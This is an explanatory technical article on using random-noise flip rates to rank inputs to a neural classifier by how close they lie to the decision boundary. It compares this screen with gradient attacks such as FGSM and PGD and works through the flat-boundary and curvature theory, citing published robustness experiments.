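# Random noise as a cheap screen for the most vulnerable inputs to a classifier

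## What a noise screen is and what it tries to find

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph, or "malware" or "harmless" for a file. Most modern classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled examples, and nearly all of them can be made to pick the wrong class by a small, carefully chosen change to an input. The change is often too small for a person to notice, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers have known of this problem in deep networks for more than a decade, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still count it among the major failures of machine learning. One standard network in their study correctly classified 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs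 in ten classes. When an attacker could shift every pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, the network's accuracy fell to 0%.

The change needed to alter a classifier's decision is barely measurable for some inputs and much larger for others. A noise screen uses little computation to guess which inputs are most vulnerable. It adds random noise to each input many times, records how the classifier's output changes, and ranks the inputs by the result, so that slower and stronger tests can start at the top of the list.

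### Scores, margin and boundary distance

A neural classifier computes one number for each class, called a score or logit, and picks the class with the highest logit. (A final step, the softmax, usually turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, without changing their order.) The margin of an input is the logit of the predicted class minus the highest logit of any other class. If "cat" scores 4.1, "dog" 3.8 and "truck" -2.0, the predicted class is "cat" and the margin is 0.3. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two logits tie and the margin is therefore zero.

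Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, give a two-class example that is small enough to work through by hand. With two classes only the difference between the scores matters, so a single number *f*(*x*) will do: its sign gives the class and its size gives the margin. Their images are small squares containing one bright line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. The vertical-line images are also very slightly brighter. Every pixel in them is higher by a small amount *b*, and every pixel in the horizontal-line images is lower by *b*. A linear classifier cannot pick up the direction of the line, but it can add up the brightness:

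*f*(*x*) = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*_d) / √*d* − 1

Here *d* is the number of pixels. The formula equals +√*d*·*b* for every vertical-line image and −√*d*·*b* for every horizontal one, so this classifier labels them all correctly, but its accuracy doesn't show how small a change can alter a label. For images of 5 by 5 pixels with *b* = 0.02, on a scale where the line itself has a brightness of about 1, every vertical-line image has a margin of 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. Darkening all 25 pixels by 0.02 reduces that margin to zero, and darkening them slightly more changes the label, although the line is still just as vertical.

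The size of that change depends on the norm, the rule for measuring length. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, here √(25 × 0.02²) = 0.1. The maximum-change norm, usually written L∞, is the largest change to any single coordinate, here 0.02. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe L∞ as a limit on the change to each pixel, with no limit on how many pixels the attacker may alter.

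The boundary distance of an input is the length of the smallest change that alters its predicted class. Lengths are Euclidean below unless another norm is named. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call the same quantity the input space margin and write it as

*d*(*x*) = inf { ‖δ‖ : class(*x* + δ) ≠ class(*x*) }

that is, the greatest lower bound on the length of a change δ that gives *x* a different class. In the line example the margin and the boundary distance are both 0.1, but only because the weights of that classifier happen to form a vector of length one. Margin is in units of score and boundary distance in units of input. Multiply every logit of a network by ten and all its margins grow tenfold, while the boundary stays where it was.

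A vulnerable input is a correctly classified input with a small boundary distance under a stated norm. The norm must be stated because it can affect which inputs qualify. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the usual test radii are 8/255 (about 0.031) in maximum change and 0.5 in Euclidean length. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean limit. A change of 0.4 to a single value is within the Euclidean limit but far exceeds the maximum-change limit.

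The threshold for "small" must also suit the model. In a standard network like the one above, every test image lies within 8/255 of the boundary, so that radius can't separate the more vulnerable images from the rest. Ngnawé and colleagues remark that boundary distances may mean little for such models. They are more useful for networks that have had some training against attack. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the public leaderboard RobustBench classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack. So for about 18 in every hundred images, the model is right on the clean version but an attacker can make it wrong, and a good screen would rank those 18 first.

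### Searching with gradients

Nobody can compute the exact boundary distance of a deep network in general, so researchers estimate it by attacking the input. Most attacks are gradient-based. They compute the loss, which grows as the output moves away from the correct label, and take its derivative with respect to the input. For each pixel, this gradient gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss.

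The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step, moving every coordinate up or down by the same amount ε according to the sign of its gradient.

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

This attack does the most damage possible to a linear two-class classifier for a given maximum change per coordinate. Darkening every pixel in the line example was one case of it. The small pushes add up. With *n* coordinates and an average weight of size *m*, the score moves by ε·*m*·*n*, which grows with the number of coordinates while ε stays fixed. In a deep network, though, the gradient is reliable only near the point where it is computed. Carlini and Wagner point out that the method is designed for speed rather than for finding the smallest possible change, and *Geometry Is Not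 Robustness* (2026) notes that later work found it to underestimate worst-case vulnerability.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start from a random point inside the allowed region around the input. They then repeatedly compute the gradient, take a small sign step, and project the result back into the region if it has left. Under the maximum-change norm, the projection clips each coordinate to within ε of its original value. They ran the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as still the standard benchmark attack.

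Each PGD step needs a forward pass through the network and a backward pass through every layer, so the attacker must have the weights, and every operation between input and loss must have a usable derivative. If a forward and backward pass together take about as much compute as three forward passes, a twenty-step run takes as much as about sixty, for one input, one starting point and one radius. Even then, a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. Salvatore and colleagues note that robust accuracy measured by attacks is only an upper bound on the true figure, since a stronger attack might succeed. Similarly, the size of the smallest change an attack finds is only an upper bound on the boundary distance.

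### The procedure

A noise screen replaces the search with sampling:

1. Choose a half-width *a* and a number of copies *N*. For each correctly classified input, draw *N* noise vectors, with every coordinate uniform between −*a* and *a*. The standard deviation of each coordinate, the noise scale, is *a*/√3.
2. Add each noise vector to the input and run the classifier on the *N* noisy copies.
3. Compute a score for the input. The simplest is the flip rate, the fraction of noisy copies that the classifier labels differently from the original.
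4. Sort the inputs by score, highest first.
5. Pass the top *k* to a stronger test, such as PGD with several random starts.

In the line example, noise of half-width 0.2 flips about 19% of the copies of an image 0.1 from the boundary and about 4% of the copies of an image twice as far away, so the screen correctly ranks the closer image as more vulnerable.

All the parts of a noise screen already exist. Software testers use a similar method to decide which inputs to test first. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) describes an earlier tool, EffiMAP, that perturbs both the model and the input, measures how much the predictions change, and prioritizes the inputs with larger changes. *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models* (2021) lists a ready-made "additive noise attack" among standard attacks.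 This attack adds Gaussian or uniform noise and increases its size until the label changes, so it gives each input a noise size instead of a flip rate.

### Average case and worst case

People who run a noise screen usually want to know how small a deliberately chosen change to an input can be and still change its label. The flip rate measures how often random noise changes the label, and the two are easy to confuse.

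*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines average-case robustness as the probability that the prediction stays the same under noise, which is one minus the flip rate in the limit of many samples. Worst-case robustness depends only on whether any change of the allowed size alters the label. The paper illustrates the difference with two points, A and B. The classifier is right on 99% of the neighbourhood around A and 1% of the neighbourhood around B. Both points are non-robust in the worst-case sense because each has a misclassified neighbour, but almost any small random change to B will lead to a misclassification.

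Conversely, an input can have a flip rate of zero and still sit very close to the boundary, and this case matters more for a screen. In the line example with noise of half-width 0.02, the input reaches the boundary only if all 25 pixels draw exactly −0.02 at once, which has probability zero. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.02 gets there in one step. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general reason, which is that noise with zero mean has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction, so its pushes toward and away from the boundary mostly cancel.

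The same is true of real networks. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in several ways and tested each model with both 100 noisy copies per image and 20-step PGD. The noise columns cover only images that the model classified correctly without noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Noisy copies still correct, half-width 8/255 | Noisy copies still correct, half-width 0.12 | Accuracy under PGD |
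|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0.0% |
| On inputs with uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0.05% |
| On PGD attacks | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 49.46% |

These three models look nearly equal if you see only the 8/255 noise column. Training on noise cut the average flip rate at that half-width from 2.36% to 0.88% but gave almost no protection against PGD. A flip rate therefore doesn't measure how safe a model is from attack. Screening is easier than comparing whole models, as the table does, because the flip rate only has to put one model's inputs in roughly the right order.

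The one firm logical link between the two quantities is that when a noisy copy changes the label, the length of its noise is an upper bound on the boundary distance, because the copy is a misclassified point that far from the input. The bound is usually loose. For linear classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues show that the length of random noise an input can tolerate exceeds its boundary distance by a factor proportional to √*d*. If no copy changes the label, the screen gives no upper bound.

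Sometimes we want to know the average case. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, associates worst-case measures with malicious settings and argues that in benign ones it is enough to keep the probability of failure below an acceptable level. For a camera with a noisy sensor and no adversary, the flip rate estimates how often noise will change the classifier's prediction in use, provided the test noise resembles the sensor's.

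### When people reach for noise

The most common reason to screen with noise is lack of access to the model. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sort attacks by what they require: gradients, scores, training data for a substitute model, or only the final label. A commercial service may return only the label, which is enough to measure a flip rate. It is also enough for their Boundary Attack, which starts from a point that the model already misclassifies and walks randomly along the boundary towards the original input. The changes it ends with are about as small as those from gradient attacks. However, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that label-only attacks can take up to tens of thousands of queries, which is a good reason to choose the inputs carefully first. Noise alone can't replace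 the attack, because searching outward along a random direction produces changes that Brendel and colleagues call orders of magnitude larger than typical gradient-based ones.

Another reason is that the pipeline may contain a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding, a hard threshold or a decision tree. A gradient attack may then fail because the gradient is useless, which can look the same from the outside as failing because the system is robust. Sampling needs only outputs, so it doesn't fail for this reason.

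The remaining reason to use noise is the volume of inputs. Someone who owns the model and has its gradients may still have too many inputs to attack them all, or may need to assess each new input as it arrives. Ngnawé and colleagues consider attacks too computationally demanding for real-time use. However, an owner can also compute the margin in a single forward pass, which makes it a serious alternative to noise.

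## Why noise can reveal how close an input is to the decision boundary

Every random change to an input moves it some distance towards or away from the decision boundary. If the boundary is flat, we know how large that movement tends to be, so we can calculate the input's distance to the boundary from the share of noisy copies that change class (the flip rate). The boundaries of real networks are only roughly flat, so the flip rate gives an estimate of the distance, which is poor for some inputs.

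### The flat boundary

Take a linear classifier with two classes and the score *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b*, where *w* is a vector of weights, one for each coordinate. Suppose that *f*(*x*) is positive, so that the label changes when the score falls below zero. A change to the input lowers the score fastest if it points straight against *w*, and each unit of its length then takes ‖*w*‖ off the score. The boundary distance is therefore

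*D* = *f*(*x*) / ‖*w*‖

Adding a noise vector *n* to the input moves it to a distance *D* + *u*·*n* from the boundary, where *u* = *w*/‖*w*‖ is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. The label changes when *u*·*n* is below −*D*. The component of the noise parallel to the boundary does not affect the score.

If the coordinates of *n* are independent normal variables with standard deviation *s*, then *u*·*n* is normal as well. Its variance is *s*²(*u*₁² + … + *u*_d²), which equals *s*² because *u* has length one. So

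flip rate = Φ(−*D*/*s*)

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *t*. The number of dimensions has dropped out.

| Boundary distance, in units of *s* | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% |
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.13% |
| 4 | 0.003% |

Φ is an increasing function, so if every input gets noise of the same scale, ranking inputs from highest to lowest flip rate also ranks them from closest to farthest from the boundary. Solving for distance gives *D* = −*s*·Φ⁻¹(flip rate). Rescaling all the weights changes the margins but not the flip rate.

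With more than two classes, a noisy copy can cross any of several boundaries. Han and colleagues give the exact flip rate for linear classifiers in this case. It depends on the distances to all the boundaries and the angles between them, so ranking inputs by flip rate can put them slightly out of order even when every boundary is flat. Suppose one input has a single boundary nearby, at 1.6*s*, and another has three boundaries at 2*s*, all at right angles to one another. The first flips on 5.5% of its copies and the second on 6.7%, even though the second is farther from its nearest boundary. If the three boundaries face in similar directions, the same copies tend to cross all of them and the effect shrinks. Halving the noise scale restores the right order here, but then even the closer input flips on fewer than one copy in a thousand.

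### Why uniform noise behaves like Gaussian noise

When each coordinate of the noise is uniform between −*a* and *a*, *u*·*n* is a weighted sum of many independent terms. By the central limit theorem, this sum is close to normal unless a few terms dominate it, even though the individual coordinates are not normal. Its standard deviation is still *s*, which for uniform noise is *a*/√3.

Han and colleagues state this as a lemma. In the limit of many dimensions, their formula holds for any noise with independent coordinates that meets Lyapunov's condition, which prevents any single term from dominating the sum. For uniform noise, the condition holds if *u*₁⁴ + … + *u*_d⁴ approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows, which happens when even the largest weight becomes a negligible part of the whole. The approximation is good with only a few dozen equal weights. For the 25-pixel line image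 at distance 0.1, with noise of half-width 0.2, the normal formula gives a flip rate of 19.3%, compared with a true rate of 19.4%.

The approximation fails when one or two coordinates carry nearly all the weight. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) gives the extreme case *w* = (1, 0, …, 0), in which the classifier uses only the first coordinate. The flip rate is then (*a* − *D*)/(2*a*) for inputs closer to the boundary than *a*, and zero for all others. Since *a* is about 1.73*s*, an input at distance 1.8*s* never flips, although the normal formula predicts a flip rate of 3.6%. With two equal weights, inputs can flip up to a distance of 2.45*s*.

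In a network, the coordinates that matter can differ from one input to the next, which can put inputs in the wrong order. An input 1.8*s* from the boundary whose class depends on a single coordinate never flips, so it ranks below an input at 2.2*s* whose boundary depends on thousands of coordinates, which flips on 1.4% of its copies. I expect this to happen more often in tabular data with a few decisive columns than in photographs. Gaussian noise avoids the problem because, for a flat boundary, the formula is exact whatever the weights.

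The distance in the formula is Euclidean, even though uniform noise fills a box. Under the maximum-change norm, the distance to a flat boundary is *f*(*x*) divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Two inputs with the same Euclidean distance and the same flip rate can differ in their maximum-change distance by a factor of up to √*d*, which occurs when one boundary depends on a single coordinate and the other depends equally on all of them. For weights that point in a random direction, Franceschi and colleagues show that the Euclidean distance divided by the maximum-change distance is close to 0.8√*d* when *d* is large. If all the inputs have boundaries like this, the two norms rank them in nearly the same order.

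### A long noise vector and a short distance

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, work through an example with a linear model. Suppose the model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image when *s* = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the boundary is 0.23 from the image. The typical length of the noise is *s*√*d*, which is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image with its 3,072 values. So if the model misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at a distance of about 5.5, there is also an error more than 20 times closer to the image.

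The noise is this long because it moves the image by about 0.1 in each of 3,072 perpendicular directions, only one of which leads straight to the boundary. In three dimensions, the typical noise vector would have a length of only 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary. The length of a noise vector is also almost no help in predicting whether that copy will flip. In the CIFAR-10 example, nearly all the noise vectors have lengths between 5.3 and 5.8, and the 1% that cross the boundary differ from the rest in direction.

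The √*d* factor that Fawzi and colleagues proved for linear classifiers in 2015 is the general version of this. They draw noise of a fixed length in a random direction and look for the greatest length at which no more than a fraction ε of the copies flip. For ε below 1/12, that length lies between

√*d* / √(2 ln(2/ε)) and √*d* / √(1 − 12ε)

times the boundary distance. At ε = 1% the two limits are 0.31√*d* and 1.07√*d*. In high dimensions the normal formula puts the true value at 0.43√*d*.

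The normal formula can be checked against their experiments, in which they trained support vector machines, an older type of classifier, to tell handwritten 4s from 5s in MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel digit images. For the linear machine, the average boundary distance was 0.08, and noise that flipped the label 1% of the time had an average length of 0.97, close to the 0.96 the formula predicts. Two machines with curved boundaries, polynomials of degree two and three, had distances of 0.19 and 0.24 and noise lengths of 2.15 and 2.51. Those lengths are 6% and 13% below what a flat boundary would give. Part of the shortfall may come from the attack, which can only overestimate the distance to a curved boundary.

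### The theorem for curved boundaries

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the result to deep networks, whose boundaries are curved, by considering the distance from an input to the boundary along a line in a random direction *v*. For a flat boundary, this distance is *D*/|*u*·*v*|. In *d* dimensions, |*u*·*v*| is typically about 1/√*d*, so the boundary is about √*d* times farther away along a random line than at its nearest point, or about 55 times farther for a CIFAR-10 image.

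Their theorem says that the same scaling holds for a curved boundary if its curvature κ is small enough. To define κ, they take each point of the boundary between two classes and fit the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays within one class, using whichever class allows only the smaller ball. κ is one divided by the smallest radius found anywhere on the boundary, so a flat boundary has κ = 0. For a single random direction the condition is

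κ·*D* ≤ 0.2 / (ζ₂·*d*), with ζ₂ = e/δ²

where δ sets how often the result may fail. With δ = 0.05 the theorem holds with a probability of at least 80%, and ζ₂ is about 1,090. For a CIFAR-10 image the condition then requires every ball to have a radius of at least 17 million times the boundary distance. I know of no network that anyone has shown to meet it. The condition is sufficient and may be far stricter than necessary, but as it stands the theorem gives a noise screen little assurance.

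The constants are loose too. Even with a flat boundary between two classes, the same δ only places the distance to the crossing point between 0.31√*d* and 33√*d* times *D*, with 90% probability. The 2016 paper calls a wide interval unavoidable for single directions. Much of the width reflects real variation, since a random direction can run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it very far away. An exact calculation for the flat case puts the middle 90% of directions between 0.5√*d* and 16√*d* times *D*. One random direction therefore reveals very little about *D*, and the flip rate is informative only because it pools many directions.

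Fawzi and colleagues tested the scaling in random subspaces, each made up of *m* random directions and all their combinations. Within each subspace they searched for the smallest change that altered the label, which was predicted to have length √(*d*/*m*) times *D*. Across four networks and 1,000 images for each, the ratio of measured to predicted length averaged between 1.00 and 1.10, even with *m* as small as *d*/100. But the ratio varied more in smaller subspaces. For the CIFAR-10 network, its standard deviation rose from 0.03 at *m* = *d*/4 to 0.19 at *m* = *d*/100. The smallest subspaces tested for CIFAR-10 had about 31 dimensions, whereas a noise screen uses single directions.

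Franceschi and colleagues use a different condition, which allows kinks and is easier to apply to a ranking. They assume that near the input the boundary stays between two parallel planes, at distances (1 − γ)*D* and (1 + γ)*D*. The flip rate must then lie between Φ(−(1 + γ)*D*/*s*) and Φ(−(1 − γ)*D*/*s*), so the screen orders two inputs correctly if the farther one is more than (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times as far away as the closer one. With γ = 0.2 that ratio is 1.5, so the screen orders inputs at 0.10 and 0.16 correctly but might swap inputs at 0.10 and 0.12. The boundary has to stay between the planes as far out as the noisy copies reach, which is many times *D*.

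### Testing the formula on networks

Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary formula against the results of a gradient attack. For each test image, they looked for the noise scale at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. If the boundary were flat, the distance to that error would be 2.33 times the noise scale. They ran the test on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For both datasets they used networks with ordinary training and networks trained on Gaussian noise, and for CIFAR-10 they also used one trained against attacks. Most of the plotted points lay close to the flat-boundary line, with the largest departures in the network trained against attacks.

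This is good evidence that the formula has the right scale, but weaker evidence for a ranking. Each plotted point shows the median of both quantities over 50 images, with bars for the middle half. A median can lie on the line even when individual images scatter widely around it, so we can't tell from the plots how often the flip rate would put two images in the wrong order. The PGD search also stopped at a distance of 1, so any image with a more distant boundary counts as 1. This affects the least vulnerable images, which matter less for screening.

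The same paper's few results for single images are mixed. One CIFAR-10 image had an error rate of about 1.7% at *s* = 0.05, which implies a distance of 0.106 to the boundary, and PGD found an error at a distance of 0.12. The network also misclassified the average of many misclassified noisy copies of that image, even though the average lay only 0.33 from the image, compared with about 2.8 for a typical noisy copy. A flat boundary would produce this result, because averaging cancels the parts of the noise that run along the boundary and leaves the part that crosses it.

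Two other images fit less well. For a CIFAR-10 image with *s* = 0.04, the paper gives a predicted distance of 0.081, but a PGD attack aimed at one class found an error at 0.159. (The paper's flip rate of 0.21% implies a distance of 0.115, and the rate would have to be 2.1% to give 0.081.) For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of the noisy copies at *s* = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle". That implies a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at the poodle class found an error at 0.189. But an attack free to choose any class got the panda classified as an indri, a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024. If the boundary were flat and that close, about 38% of the noisy copies would be classified as indris. The paper doesn't give the rate for that class, so we can't tell whether the formula failed or the poodle was the wrong class to count. Because the nearest error could be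 in any class, a screen should count every change of class.

Franceschi and colleagues provide some supporting evidence from individual images. Storing an image with fewer brightness levels adds rounding errors that behave roughly like uniform noise. For each of 8,000 ImageNet images, they found the smallest number of bits at which the network VGG-19 kept its original label, and compared it with the number predicted from the image's estimated distance to the decision boundary. They report a good match, but the measure is coarse because removing one bit doubles the rounding error and adding one halves it.

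### How curvature breaks the link

The flip rate can be a poor guide to the boundary distance when the boundary has an extreme shape. Suppose a classifier is right about every input within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong about every input beyond that. With *s* = 0.1, about 1% of the noisy copies land outside this sphere. A flat boundary at 0.23, about 25 times closer, gives the same flip rate. Suppose instead that the wrong class fills only a tiny pocket right beside the image. The boundary is then very close, but noise almost never hits the pocket, so the flip rate is close to zero. Fawzi and colleagues encountered such pockets in 2015 in support vector machines that use a radial basis function, which classify by similarity to stored examples. They left these machines out of their noise measurements because the tolerated noise could be infinite for one of the classes.

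The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Ford and colleagues apply to images, guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies lie within −*s*·Φ⁻¹(flip rate) of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. It gives no bound for the clean input. In the sphere example, a typical noisy copy is only about 0.17 from an error, while the clean image is 5.71 away.

Much gentler curvature matters as well, because noise moves the input sideways in thousands of directions at once. Suppose that the boundary bends away from the input with an average curvature *k* over the *d* − 1 sideways directions. The noise moves the copy by about *s* in each of them, and the small retreats of the boundary add up to roughly ½(*d* − 1)*k**s*². If no few directions dominate, the flip rate is then close to

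Φ(−(*D* + ½(*d* − 1)*k**s*²) / *s*)

With *D* = 0.23, *s* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.015, the boundary bends away from the input by another 0.23, and the flip rate falls from 1% to about two in a million. If the boundary bends towards the input by the same amount, the flip rate rises to about 50%. But a curvature of 0.015 corresponds to a circle of radius 67, which is longer than the diagonal of the whole CIFAR-10 image space. Over a sideways distance of 0.5, such a boundary deviates from a straight line by about 0.002. This is too small to see in the pictures of two-dimensional slices that both the 2016 paper and Ford and colleagues use to show how flat the boundaries look.

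If every input had the same average curvature, the ranking would stay the same, since all the distances would shift by the same amount. The ranking changes when the shift varies between inputs by more than their distances do. Measurements of real boundaries suggest that the shift is not zero. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of CIFAR-10 networks with a method that they say corrects errors in earlier estimates. Every boundary point they examined curved towards the input in some directions and away from it in others. In networks with ordinary training, the average curvature tended to be away from the input, so noise should flip fewer copies than it would with a flat boundary at the same distance. Curvature was also smaller in random subspaces than in those that an attack picks out, which helps explain why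 the flat formula works as well as it does for noise.

Paiton and colleagues also found that an image can have many nearby stretches of boundary. For each of 100 images, they searched for the smallest change that altered the class, then repeatedly for the smallest at right angles to all the previous ones, until they had 50 directions. In a network with ordinary training, each of the first ten directions led to an error within a distance of 0.5. With ten classes and flat boundaries, the search would have found at most nine directions. Additional stretches of boundary raise the flip rate without changing *D*, as the three boundaries did in the linear example, while a boundary that bends away from the image lowers the flip rate.

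Less noise reduces the effect of curvature. The shift in the formula grows with the square of the noise scale *s*, so halving *s* cuts the shift to a quarter. This brings the ranking closer to a ranking by distance, but it also makes flips much rarer.

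## Choosing the noise and the score to record

Weak noise almost never changes a label, and very strong noise wipes out the image. The useful noise levels in between are much larger than the attacks the screen is meant to predict, so it is easy to choose too little noise.

### Noise as small as the attack

If a CIFAR-10 image is 0.23 from a flat boundary whose 3,072 weights follow a bell curve, an attacker who moves every value by the same amount, each in its worst direction, needs a shift of 0.23 / (0.8 × 55.4) = 0.0052, or about 1.3/255. Noise with a half-width of 8/255, the usual attack radius, is larger than this shift, but its noise scale is only 0.018. The boundary is therefore 12.7 noise scales away, and the formula Φ(−*D*/*s*) gives a flip rate of about 3 in 10³⁷, too low for any practical number of copies to produce a flip. A flip rate of 1% needs a half-width of about 44/255, some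 33 times the attacker's shift.

Noise of half-width 8/255 reaches a flip rate of 1% only for images within 0.042 of the boundary. Some images are that close to an ordinary network's boundary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, tested a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 images it classified correctly. Uniform noise changed 0.29% of its predictions at a half-width of 4/255, 0.70% at 8/255 and 2.74% at 16/255. Ten steps of PGD at the same three radii changed 65%, 94% and 99.95%. An average flip rate of 0.70% could mean that every image flips on one copy in 143, or that 2% of the images flip on about a third of their copies and the rest never flip. The flat-boundary formula makes something like the second case much more likely. A screen at this scale would then pick out a few images very close to the boundary and leave the rest tied at zero.

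### Noise at two, five and ten times the attack's length

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, argue that random noise is a hopelessly inefficient way to detect vulnerability. They consider an input at distance *e* from a flat boundary and draw noise uniformly from a ball of radius *r* in *n* dimensions. The probability that one draw changes the label is then at most

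½ (1 − *e*²/*r*²)^(*n*/2)

They also trained a network on each pair of CIFAR-10 classes to tell the two apart, then attacked every correctly classified image by computing the gradient once and moving the image along it until the label changed. To each image they could attack this way, they added 2,000 noise vectors one at a time, each scaled to a multiple of the length of that image's attack. They counted an image as susceptible if any of the 2,000 changed its label. The last column below gives the median for test images over nine of the class pairs.

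| Noise radius, as a multiple of the attack's length | Upper bound on the flip rate, flat boundary | Images with at least one flip in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 in 10¹⁹³ | 0.17% |
| 5 | 3 in 10²⁸ | 2.57% |
| 10 | 1 in 10⁷ | 40.57% |

In the last row, the upper bound on the share of images that flip at least once in 2,000 draws is 0.02%. The measured share is about two thousand times larger, so something in the flat-boundary account must be wrong for these networks.

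The attacks may have been longer than necessary. An image has an even chance of at least one flip in 2,000 draws if its flip rate is 0.035%, which corresponds to a distance of 3.4 noise scales if the boundary is flat. Noise at ten times the attack's length puts the end of the attack at 5.5 noise scales. The true boundary distance would therefore have to be about 60% of the attack's length, which is quite plausible for an attack that follows a single gradient in a straight line. By the same reasoning, the attacks would have to be 3.3 times too long for 2.57% of the images and 8 times too long for 0.17%, or about three images in one class pair. Sutton and colleagues tried lengths in steps of about 0.02, so an image that almost touches the boundary could easily have a recorded attack many times longer than its distance.

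Two of the example images fit this explanation. For a cat with an attack of length 1.94, adding random noise ten times that long changed the classifier's prediction on 83 of 2,000 copies, which corresponds to a distance of 0.61 under the flat-boundary formula. For an aeroplane with an attack of length 0.39, noise ten times that long changed the prediction on 4 of 2,000 copies, which gives a distance of 0.20. A multi-step attack on the same images could check whether errors exist at those distances.

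Curvature could also produce the gap if the boundary bends towards the images. For aeroplanes against cars, where the average attack has length 1.25, an average curvature of only about 0.006 would be enough. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundaries of their ordinary networks tended to bend away from the input, but those networks had ten classes and the networks here have two.

A third possibility is that noise this strong no longer tests the neighbourhood of the image. For an attack of length 1.25, noise ten times as long has a scale of 0.23 per value, on images whose values run from 0 to 1. Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, found that under very strong input noise a network's predictions stop depending on the input and tend to collapse onto one dominant class. In a two-class task, a complete collapse would flip every image of the other class, or about half of all images. At ten times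 the attack's length, 40.6% to 45.1% of images were susceptible in five of the nine class pairs, and 6.4% to 16.7% in the other four. Attacks in the first five pairs were mostly longer, with averages of 0.77 to 1.41 against 0.37 to 0.83, so the noise was stronger too. Partial collapse would produce this pattern, but longer attacks may also be further from the shortest possible ones, so the pattern isn't conclusive.

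Sutton and colleagues conclude that the number of samples a noise-based detector needs grows exponentially with the dimension *n*. This follows only if the noise length stays at a fixed multiple of the boundary distance. If the noise scale *s* of each coordinate stays fixed instead, the length grows as *s*√*n* and the bound approaches ½ exp(−*D*²/2*s*²), which does not depend on *n*. They acknowledge that the result changes for noise with a fixed maximum change per coordinate. Their theorem is therefore a strong argument against noise about as long as the attack, but not against a screen that uses much longer noise. For a 1% flip rate on a flat boundary, the noise must be 24 times as long as the boundary distance on CIFAR-10 and 167 times as long on ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels. Noise ten times as long as the attack flipped only 2.5% and 1.4% of the attackable ImageNet images in two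 pretrained networks.

The paper also includes a model in which noise keeps working in any number of dimensions. The two classes fill two half-balls that touch along their flat faces. As the dimension grows, the distance from a typical point to the boundary shrinks at the same rate as the noise component perpendicular to the boundary, so the flip rate settles at a value above zero. The screen depends on the ratio of these two lengths, which the user controls through the noise scale.

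### Setting the scale

Suppose two inputs lie at slightly different distances from flat boundaries, and each gets the same number of noisy copies. The difference between their flip counts is largest relative to its sampling error when both inputs are about 1.6 noise scales from the boundary, where the flip rate is close to 6%. At flip rates of 2% and 16%, the comparison is still at least 85% as precise. A flip rate near 2% is the better choice because the distortion from curvature grows with the square of the noise scale. For inputs at a distance of 0.23, this rate requires a half-width of about 50/255.

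That figure assumes a flat boundary, and some networks' predictions flip often at much smaller half-widths. With a single flat boundary, no correctly classified image can have a flip rate above 50%, yet the ordinary ResNet-18 in the PRBench tests averaged 53% at a half-width of 31/255. The network with the same architecture and data but trained on PGD attacks averaged about 5%, so a half-width that suits one model can be useless for another.

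The right noise scale is quicker to find with a small trial than from theory. The trial can use a few hundred inputs, starting at a half-width of 4/255 and doubling it until the most sensitive tenth of the inputs flip on a few percent of their noisy copies. If the budget for stronger tests covers a different share of the inputs, that share should replace the tenth. Every input must then get the same scale, or the flip rates will not be comparable.

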